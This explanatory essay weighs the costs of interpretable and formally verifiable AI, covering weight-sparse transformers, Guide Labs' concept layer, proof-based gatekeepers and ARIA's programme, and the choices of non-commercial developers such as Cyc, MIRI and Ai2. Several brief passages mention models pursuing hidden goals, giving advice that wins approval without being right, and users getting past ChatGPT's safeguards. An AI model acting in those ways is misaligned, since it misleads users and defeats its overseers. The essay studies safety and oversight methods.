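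Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of chosen tasks. They had a language model write a short description of when a weight matters, then checked the description against new text. In two sparse transformers, 12 to 31% of the weights had a single description that passed. A conference abstract on the same experiment, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% of the nonzero weights, compared with 5 to 9% in two ordinary transformers. Sparsity helps, but by either set of figures, roughly two-thirds or more of the weights left in the sparse models have no such description.

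The circuits may also be less accurate than they look. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, reproduces the main results but also presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the full model computes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their own test, which holds the rest of the network at its average activity. In early experiments, they found it much harder to pass a test that replaces that activity with values from unrelated text.

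### Why sparse models need so much computation

Gao and colleagues say their models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips do most of their arithmetic in units designed to multiply full tables of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. If 999 of every 1,000 numbers are zero, the fast units spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero. The rest of the chip can skip the zeros but is only about a sixteenth as fast.

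Gao and colleagues think that even a chip built for sparse models could not match the efficiency of ordinary chips, because the wiring needed to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit would take up space that an ordinary chip uses for arithmetic. If they are right, this is not just one of Hooker's hardware lotteries, in which a readable method loses because chipmakers designed for another one. A developer without rivals could commission better chips for sparse models but would still lose some efficiency.

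The training method also wastes computation. Many neurons stop being useful, and the models learn better if they start with all their connections and lose them gradually, so early training takes as much computation as it would for an ordinary model of the same size. The researchers think the training could be made much more efficient.

Making a model sparser without changing its size makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and capability, because each neuron has fewer connections and training can choose from more ways to arrange them. So far, the researchers have found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, the paper's lead author, leogao (2025), says developers will probably never use the method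 to train the most capable models directly. He hopes instead to produce a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3.

Other researchers look for circuits in existing models to avoid the substantial extra computation of training sparse ones. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. However, a developer who extracts circuits from an existing model is still using the opaque model.

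### Guide Labs' concept layer

Guide Labs' model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of general text, mathematics and code. Most of it is an ordinary transformer, although it fills in blanks several at a time instead of always predicting the next token. In a normal language model, the last layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, which a final step turns into a score for every possible token. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes how the company puts a concept layer between the hidden state and that final step.

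The concept layer rewrites the hidden state as a sum of concepts. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), about 33,000 of these have labels that people can read, and the model found about 100,000 others during training. A remainder holds whatever the concepts miss. The final step only multiplies and adds, so each word's score splits exactly into contributions:

score of a word = sum over concepts of (activation × the concept's weight for that word) + remainder

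Suppose the model is about to output "antibiotics" (the numbers are invented). A labelled concept for infectious disease has an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 4 for this word, so it contributes 3.6. A concept for clinical prose contributes 0.5, an unlabelled concept 0.4 and the remainder −0.2, for a total score of 4.3. A user can see that infectious disease was the main influence and can switch that concept off, which lowers the score to 0.7. The sum doesn't show why the concept's activation was 0.9.

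Guide Labs supplied the labels by building a system that tags passages with topics such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine. It also added one loss term that rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts, another that discourages labelled and unlabelled concepts from carrying the same information, and a third that pushes the remainder towards zero.

### The claim that it costs little

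Guide Labs, the developer, describes the reduction in performance as "a fixed offset, not a growing tax" in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The evidence comes from the company's technical report of the same name, for which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of language model in a range of sizes, each with and without the concept layer. For a given amount of computation, the models with the layer had a slightly higher loss, and the gap did not grow as the amount increased.

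This is the right kind of comparison, because each pair differs only in the concept layer. But the paired models were small, and the company's forecast for Steerling extrapolates from them to about a thousand times more computation. Some of the improvement with size comes from the concept layer taking up a smaller share of larger models. The list of labelled concepts is the same length at every size, so the layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their fitted trends too steep.

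The extrapolation is uncertain. One of their fits estimates that, with unlimited computation, the remaining loss would be 1.86 for ordinary next-word models and 1.19 for the same models with the concept layer, which would mean that adding the layer eventually makes a model much better. But the second estimate has a 90% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.6, and a fit this imprecise can't rule out a penalty at much larger sizes. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the forecast of 2.61.

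The company also compares Steerling with other developers' models on seven tests of language, knowledge and mathematics. One of them, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. The last column below is calculated from the company's figures.

| Model | Training computation, relative to Steerling | Average of seven tests | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
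| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Guide Labs says Steerling comes within about 10% of the other models on average, which is roughly right. It beats two of them, but only because of its score on GSM8K, which a late stage of training with extra mathematics raised from 14% to 44%. LLaDA, which also fills in blanks, scores ten points higher overall with about twice the computation.

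These differences don't isolate the effect of interpretability, because the developers used different data and methods, which could account for a gap in either direction. Settling the matter would require comparing Steerling with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without a concept layer. Outsiders would find it hard to train one because Guide Labs has released code for running Steerling but not for training it.

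### Whether the labelled concepts drive the output

The final score is a sum of the concepts' contributions, so changing a concept's activation has to change the score. In the example above, switching off infectious disease lowers it by exactly 3.6. The forum post *Steerling-8B* therefore goes too far in objecting that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any effect on its decisions.

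However, a concept's label may not describe everything the concept carries. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also holds information about gender. A user would see that "sports" had influenced an answer when the real reason was gender. The researchers had a language model rate how well the words most strongly associated with each labelled concept fit its label, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5.

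Much of the output may also come from concepts that have no label. Guide Labs reports that at least 84% of the contribution to each word comes through the concept layer, but this figure combines labelled concepts with those the model learned without labels. The rest comes from the remainder, which bypasses the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried training a smaller model without a remainder, but it was noticeably less capable, so they kept it. The small loss of capability they report is therefore for a final step that is only partly readable, and making it more fully readable would have meant a larger loss.

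The layers below the concept layer, which turn a question into a set of activations, are as opaque as those of any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this: "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

Steerling did poorly in one independent test. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave it 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Steerling detected 51 of the hazards. For the cases written by a physician, the researchers then changed the concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard. Surprisingly, the best setting switched these concepts off. It corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but undid 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing concepts at random corrected 26 and undid 29, and the difference was not statistically significant.

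This is a reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt that editing a labelled concept has the effect its label suggests. Steerling flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart before any editing. If the model hasn't learned that a drug combination is dangerous, changing its concepts won't help. Basu and colleagues also argue that the concepts contribute very little, because 99.92% of their activations were below 0.01. But only a few of the 33,000 concepts apply to any one passage, so most activations would be close to zero even if the concept layer worked perfectly.

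Guide Labs also had trouble with steering, its term for deliberately strengthening or weakening a concept. In a test near the end of the main training run, about a third of the concepts did not respond no matter how strongly the researchers steered them. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency than steering. The company then trained Steerling specifically to respond to steering, and in a trial this extra training improved the results without lowering scores on other tests. Users can therefore control a concept more reliably if developers train the model for it, but a readable sum does not automatically provide that control.

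### Why the two costs differ

The sparse models are inefficient because the restriction limits how they can carry out every step, but it also lets a researcher follow a simple calculation from the input to the answer. Guide Labs mainly restricts the form of the last step, so training can shape the rest of the network freely. Users can see which topics influenced a word, but not how the model determined that those topics applied.

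Backpack language models, an earlier design that John Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford built in 2023, are also only partly interpretable. They give every word several fixed meanings and score the next word from a weighted sum of them. People can inspect the meanings, but an opaque transformer computes the weights that determine how much each one counts. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of an ordinary model with 124 million, so the penalty for interpretability was again small.

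Models with a concept layer have less overhead and are enough for some purposes. A publisher that wants to know whether a model drew on medical or legal material could use a list of concepts. A developer that wants to know whether a model is following a hidden goal would need to understand how it reaches its decisions, because the model might make them in the unreadable layers and pass only ordinary topics to the concept layer. The sparse models remove much more of the opacity, so their overhead is the better guide to what a developer without rivals would have to accept, although it comes from very small models that are themselves only partly readable.

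### How long a developer would have to wait

A developer can pay for interpretability by waiting until more computation is available. Suppose an interpretable model needs k times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and the largest training runs grow by a factor of g each year. After t years they have grown by a factor of gᵗ. A developer with a training run of that size can then match today's best opaque model once gᵗ = k, so:

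delay in years = ln k / ln g

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computation behind leading models was growing four to five times a year. If computation grows fivefold a year, a multiplier of 100 means a delay of 2.9 years (ln 100 / ln 5), and a multiplier of 1,000 means 4.3 years. Two years of growth would cover a multiplier of 25, so researchers would have to make sparse models 4 to 40 times more efficient to cut the delay to two years. If the concept layer's multiplier were as high as 2, the delay would be about five months.

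The developer would stay three or four years behind for as long as these figures held. That lag would probably ruin a company whose rivals used opaque models, but a developer without rivals could accept it. Waiting would provide enough computation to train a sparse model, but each answer could still cost 100 times as much as one from an ordinary model of the same ability.

Above all, the calculation assumes that k is the same for a leading model as for a tiny one, and nobody has tested this. Suppose, using invented figures, that k doubles with every tenfold increase in computation and a leading model uses a million times more computation than the ordinary models in OpenAI's comparison. Then k would be 64 times higher for the leading model, and the delay would be 5.4 to 6.9 years instead of 2.9 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues found that training a sparse model on more text made it more capable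 but generally made its circuits larger, which suggests that readability could become harder to maintain. They also raise the possibility that very capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no delay would be long enough.

But k could also fall. Very few people have worked on sparse training, while thousands have spent years making ordinary transformers efficient. The range of 100 to 1,000 therefore comes from comparing an early method with a mature one.

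The growth rate is also a problem, because training runs have grown so fast partly as a result of companies spending more to stay ahead of one another. A developer without rivals might keep its budget fixed and rely on computation becoming cheaper. If the price of computation halved every two years, g would be about 1.41, and the delay would be 13 years for a multiplier of 100 and 20 years for 1,000. A developer without competition could therefore wait more easily for an interpretable model, but would probably have to wait much longer.

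## What verifiable designs can and cannot replace

A developer could leave a system opaque and look for a proof that its actions stay within agreed limits. A developer without rivals might prefer this to waiting years for enough computation to train an interpretable language model, provided someone can write down the limits and the proof doesn't take too many resources.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

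*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proven upper limit on the chance of serious harm. It argues that testing alone can't provide one, because testers may miss a failure that somebody else later finds. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release.

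Their proposal has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is accurate, a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it fails to.

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the car's parts, the roads, the weather and how other drivers might behave. The specification would be a set of driving rules, some of which take priority over others. The verifier would have to show that the driving system obeys these rules in the situations the world model covers. While the car is moving, a monitor would check that the model's assumptions still hold, and a simpler backup system would take over if they didn't.

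Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to include in their calculations the chance that the world model is wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a proof covering 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in 1,000 and 99% if ε is one in 100,000.

People need to understand the world model even if the AI stays opaque, but the world model may be much simpler than the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than any program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that in some fields, making the AI's decisions readable may be easier than modeling its surroundings.

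They also expect verification to become cheaper with use. Once researchers have agreed on a specification and built the tools, checking another system should cost much less. Developers have to repeat thorough tests for each new model, so a firm in a hurry can save money by testing less. On cost, proof would also suit a competitive industry better than sparse training, which makes every training run and every answer more expensive.

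*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that hardware enforce the requirement. Software would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and graphics chips would run only software with such a proof. A DNA synthesiser would fill only orders that came with a proof of safety. Like the duty of American lenders to give reasons, this would bind every competitor, but companies and states would have to agree on a worldwide standard.

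Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful verified systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would learn useful algorithms, which developers would turn into ordinary code with a proof. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy case. Researchers used an automated method to extract the algorithm from a network that had learned to add numbers and express it as Python code. They then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. Nobody has done this for anything like a language model.

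### What proof has cost

Proof has taken a lot of work even for programs designed to be verified. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. According to Ammann (2026) in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, about 340 lines per person-year, verifying a million lines would take some 2,900 person-years.

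Some of this effort came from being first. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published the main proof in 2009, estimated that the proof took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into tools and methods they could reuse. They thought a similar kernel would take about eight person-years to build and verify, roughly twice the effort of building an ordinary kernel of that size.

The proofs seem to have been useful. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA funded verified flight-control software for several vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and Ammann reports that expert attackers could not break it.

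Neural networks are harder to verify than ordinary code. The standard test case is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replace a large table of recommended manoeuvres. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and six layers of 50 neurons. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, including that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, a network never reports that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

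A network with two neurons is enough to show why such proofs are difficult:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

output = h₁ − h₂

Suppose a developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 2. Bounding each neuron separately doesn't work, because h₁ can be as high as 2 and h₂ as low as 0, which seems to allow an output of 2. The verifier has to consider two cases. If x is at most 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is more than 1, the output is x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1.

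Each neuron of this kind can be on or off, so each added neuron can double the number of cases. The 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification programs can rule out most of these without examining them one by one, but the program Katz and colleagues used still took hours or days to check some properties and ran out of time on others.

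The methods have improved a great deal since then. The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many. Proofs about large image networks also tend to be narrow. A typical one shows only that slightly altering the pixels of one particular photograph won't change the network's answer.

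### Whether anyone can write the specification

Faster verification would not help a developer that couldn't describe what it wanted to prove. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this is a serious obstacle for AI systems that act in the real world. He says that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to collect data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

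Omohundro replies in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers have formal models of their fields, and some researchers are translating such models into languages that a computer can check. He adds that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because developers can design new ones to be verifiable.

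This reply works well for circuits and bridges but less well for living things. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could work out from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, since toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says one proposal involving biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

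Some harms are hard to specify even in software, where programmers can know everything about the system. Another commenter on Dickson's post points out that a programmer can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but the program might also send a series of ordinary requests to a remote database and trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover every way that innocent-looking actions could break something else. It could easily ban the program from affecting anything outside itself, but that would make the program useless.

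Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so other people can challenge them. This is true, but it gives no reason to expect a strong guarantee. They also argue that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacking AI needs to understand the world only well enough for one plan to succeed, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers everything the system might do. The AI's understanding could also be as unreadable as the rest of its network.

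### Opaque authors and simple checkers

Proof is more practical when an opaque model writes it and a simple program checks it. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, as it was for the enormous proof about Pythagorean triples. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. If the checker and its assumptions are sound, a proof that passes is valid whether it came from a mathematician or from a neural network that nobody understands or trusts.

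Developers can treat some machines in the same way. Suppose a heating controller halves the gap between the actual and the desired temperature every minute. The square of the gap falls by three quarters each minute, so a gap that starts at 4 degrees can never grow larger. The squared gap is a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose steady fall proves that a system settles down. Nobody could write such a function by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid, but Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that developers can train another network to represent one, and that checking the function takes far less work than finding it.

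Machines have become much better at writing proofs. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems from the Metamath library in 2020, and one from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

Language models can now write verified code. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which off-the-shelf models had to write both a program and a proof that it met its specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming. The tasks differed between languages, so these figures don't show which language is easiest. Most of the programs were also far smaller than an operating system. In 2026 the Lean FRO,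 which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate the widely used compression library zlib into Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

The zlib proof also shows why the choice of specification matters. A program that left every file unchanged would have the same property without compressing anything. Users also want small files, reasonable speed and a format other programs can read, and a proof covers these only if the specification includes them.

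A developer doesn't always have to choose between opaque and verifiable AI, because it can use an opaque model to write software that others can verify. Competition may even help, since the companies competing to build stronger opaque models are also making proofs easier to produce. This counts against the view that competition deprives the alternatives to opaque AI of resources, at least where the alternative is verified software. But verified software does only what its specification describes, so it doesn't replace the general abilities of the model that wrote it.

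### ARIA's change of course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It wanted this to persuade other countries that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before anyone acts on them.

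ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, mostly at universities, that the agency funded to develop mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA also offered £14.2 million for software tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on applications. ARIA planned to give another £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose gatekeeper.

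In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that models would soon gain many of the abilities the programme needed without its help, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

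ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. By late 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks what they build.

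The programme runs until the end of 2027 and has so far produced mostly groundwork. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved, but it is still building and testing its AI tools with companies. Because ARIA cancelled the general-purpose gatekeeper, the programme is unlikely to show whether one would work.

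ARIA does not compete for customers, but the speed of commercial AI progress still changed its plans. Companies' opaque models made a specialised model look unnecessary. ARIA had also thought that developers might keep the most dangerous capabilities off the open market, but concluded that they would not. A developer with no rivals could have held its model back until a gatekeeper was ready. The developer might still have used an opaque model to write the proofs, because nobody has found a readable system that writes them as well.

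### Advice, persuasion and action

A gatekeeper would be hardest to build for the tasks people most often give language models. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what happens afterwards, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would then have to find out what it believes, which is hard with an opaque model. They could also use a substitute measure, such as whether a panel of doctors approves of the advice, but a system that is good at winning approval may learn to give advice that only sounds right.

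Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest that the world model could list a range of things a person might do, and that the verifier could show the system to be safe whichever they do. This could work for a self-driving car, since other drivers can only brake, accelerate or turn within physical limits. It would work much less well for medical advice, because a reader might take ten times the recommended dose, and almost no useful advice is safe whatever the reader does with it. If the developer assumes that readers will follow the instructions, the guarantee won't cover those who don't.

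Persuasion is even harder to verify. A checker could confirm that every factual claim in an argument appears in a trusted database, but the argument could still mislead people by leaving something out. To prevent this, the specification would have to define fair persuasion, which people disagree about, and the world model would have to predict how the argument would affect readers' beliefs.

An AI agent that acts for a company could have some provable limits. A checker could block any payment above a fixed sum or any login without valid credentials, whatever the agent's reasons. But the agent could still sign a bad contract or give a customer false information without breaking either rule. If the developer kept adding rules to prevent such mistakes, the agent would eventually be able to do only what somebody had thought of in advance.

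The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes AI that writes verified software, but says that building such software instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive. A developer without rivals could ignore that objection, but it would still have to go without a general adviser or agent, or use one whose most important effects it could not verify.

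## What developers with little commercial pressure have chosen

Governments, charities and universities have built AI without having to sell it, though nobody has observed a developer with no rivals. If commercial competition is the main cause of opacity, these developers should choose readable methods more often than companies do. Their choices are imperfect evidence, because most of these developers had small budgets, relied on industry's tools or competed in some other way.

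### Japan's logic machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992 and spent more than 50 billion yen (about $400 million) on it. The ministry wanted Japanese computer makers to lead the industry instead of following IBM. It hoped to develop machines that could hold a conversation, translate and give expert advice. Companies lent staff to a central research institute, but the government paid for the work and the institute had no products to sell.

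The researchers chose logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer answers a question by proving something from them. A program about families might contain one rule and two facts:

X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

Aiko is a parent of Ben. Ben is a parent of Chie.

If someone asks for Aiko's grandchildren, the computer tries Ben as Y, finds that Ben is a parent of Chie, and answers "Chie". The steps of the proof are also the reason for the answer, so a small program of this kind is interpretable by design.

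The researchers gave up some of this clarity for speed. Suppose Aiko has another child, Dan, who has no children. Prolog, the best-known logic language, might try Dan first, fail, and go back to try Ben. Going back is awkward when hundreds of processors work at once, because one processor may have to undo results that others have already used. So the researchers designed languages in which the computer commits to one option and drops the rest. A program that committed to Dan would find no grandchild, so programmers had to organise the search themselves and could no longer read a program simply as a list of statements about families.

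The project built several parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, and one of its theorem provers settled some open questions in algebra. But it never produced machines that could converse, and ordinary workstations improved so quickly that few people wanted special hardware for logic. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The ministry's next large computing programme included research on neural networks.

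The Japanese programme was part of a national race and, like America's spending on symbolic AI, it favoured a readable method. But neural networks were hardly an option in 1982; the paper that popularised backpropagation, the efficient way to calculate the slopes for gradient descent in a many-layered network, did not appear until 1986. The planners chose a readable method because it looked most promising at the time, not because they preferred legibility to a stronger opaque method.

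### Forty years of writing down common sense

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge in formal logic. It began at MCC, a research consortium that American computer companies had formed in response to the Fifth Generation project. In the mid-1990s it became a separate company, Cycorp, which did contract work for the military, intelligence agencies and businesses. Despite these contracts, Lenat was under little pressure to keep up with other AI developers, and he kept to the same approach until he died in 2023.

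The 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, retells a story about Cyc and a man named Fred who shaves with an electric razor. Cyc had a rule that people have no electrical parts, but it treated Fred and his razor as a single thing while he was shaving, so it asked whether he was still a person. As with XCON, people could find and correct the statements behind this mistake, but a program without common sense can make endless mistakes of this kind.

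In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu puts the eventual total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is nearly six times the labour Lenat expected and more than a hundred times as many statements as he expected rules, though many of the statements are simple facts. Even so, Cyc never became able to learn most of what it needed by reading.

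No other project has spent as much time on a readable method as Cyc, and its result is evidence against the view that such methods only need more time. But 2,000 person-years over forty years averages only about 50 people at a time. Cycorp also published few results that outsiders could check, so it is hard to say how far Cyc got. And Cyc relied on people to supply its knowledge, which Sutton warns against in "The Bitter Lesson", so it tells us little about readable methods that learn for themselves.

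### MIRI's alternative to gradient descent

In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, began looking for new foundations for optimisation that were "designed for transparency" and could replace gradient descent (Soares 2018). The researchers wanted a method that could be applied as widely as gradient descent and would make parts of a system's thinking transparent without returning to symbolic AI and its handwritten knowledge. They weren't trying to match machine learning on efficiency, speed of development or ease of use.

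MIRI's researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and thought about the code in terms of abstract theory. Soares warned that their methods would not be able to sort pictures of cats any time soon. He expected most people outside MIRI to see the work as only of academic interest.

Donors paid for this work. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 on all its activities, and had received $4.38 million from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (MIRI 2020). In the same update, Soares judged that the search for an alternative to gradient descent had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, though some of their colleagues were still trying to rescue it. Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too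 hard or the theory was wrong.

He gave another reason for stopping. MIRI's staff believed that other developers might soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Their own research was going too slowly to be ready in time. MIRI had no product and no commercial rivals, but it still had a deadline because other developers were moving quickly. A developer with no rivals of any kind could have continued the research for another twenty years.

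MIRI's failure suggests that a transparent alternative to gradient descent was not easy to find, since its researchers badly wanted one and were willing to accept a very inefficient one. It doesn't show that such a method is impossible, because a small group worked on it for about three years and kept the technical details private, so nobody else could judge the ideas or build on them.

### Nonprofits that chose deep learning

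OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders announced that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and donors gave it about $130 million over the next few years. It worked on deep learning from the start, and its research director, Ilya Sutskever, was one of the three people who built AlexNet. In 2018, while still a nonprofit, it trained its first GPT language model. That year it also trained neural networks to play the video game Dota 2, using 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores.

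OpenAI's leaders decided they needed far more computation than donations could buy. They created a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that year. So OpenAI chose an opaque method first and came under commercial pressure later, partly because that method kept improving with more computation.

But OpenAI saw Google as a rival from the start. In a 2015 email that became public in a lawsuit, co-founder Sam Altman told Elon Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. An organisation set up to build it before Google had little reason to try a slower method.

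The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, is a more useful case because its founder had already paid for a readable alternative. In the early 2000s Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, funded Project Halo, in which three teams translated 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into formal logic. Their programs answered questions from an advanced school exam and had to justify each answer in English. The best program did about as well as a student who passes, but encoding the textbook cost about $10,000 a page.

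Allen founded Ai2 in 2014, and its researchers later built Aristo, a program that took school science exams. In a 2016 contest, the best program from any team scored 59% on questions for 13- and 14-year-olds. By 2019 Aristo scored more than 90% on a similar exam, excluding questions with diagrams. Most of the improvement came from neural language models such as Google's BERT. Ai2 had no need to sell Aristo, but it adopted the opaque method because it got far more answers right. Ai2 also benefited from Google's research without paying for it, which no readable method could offer.

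In 2024 Ai2 released OLMo, the first in a series of language models. It published the training data, the code and versions of the model from different stages of training, as well as the final weights. It later added a tool that finds passages in the training data that match part of an answer word for word. This makes OLMo less training-opaque than most language models, although a matching passage may not be the reason for the answer. The model is a standard transformer, and its computations are as hard to follow as those of a commercial one.

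Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre made a similar choice with Apertus, which they released in 2025. They trained it on a public supercomputer, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, and published its data, code and weights. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. Apertus is also a transformer, but its developers left a small share of the words out of the training loss so that the model would be less likely to memorise and repeat whole passages. They also excluded material from websites whose owners had objected to AI training.

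The Swiss developers of Apertus were willing to alter the training method for the sake of three public values: privacy, copyright and openness. They could have added legibility, but nobody had yet shown how to train a language model of that size whose workings people could understand. They also wanted people to use Apertus instead of foreign companies' models, so it had to be reasonably capable.

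### LawZero's honest predictor

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, launched the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts its initial funding at $30 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article, gives $40 million, which could be the same sum in Canadian dollars.

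LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI", which would predict what will happen without goals of its own. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, who work on it, say that agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act. They hope to make a system very intelligent while limiting its goals and its means to act. The Scientist AI's core is still a neural network, so LawZero is trying more to make an opaque system safe than to make it readable.

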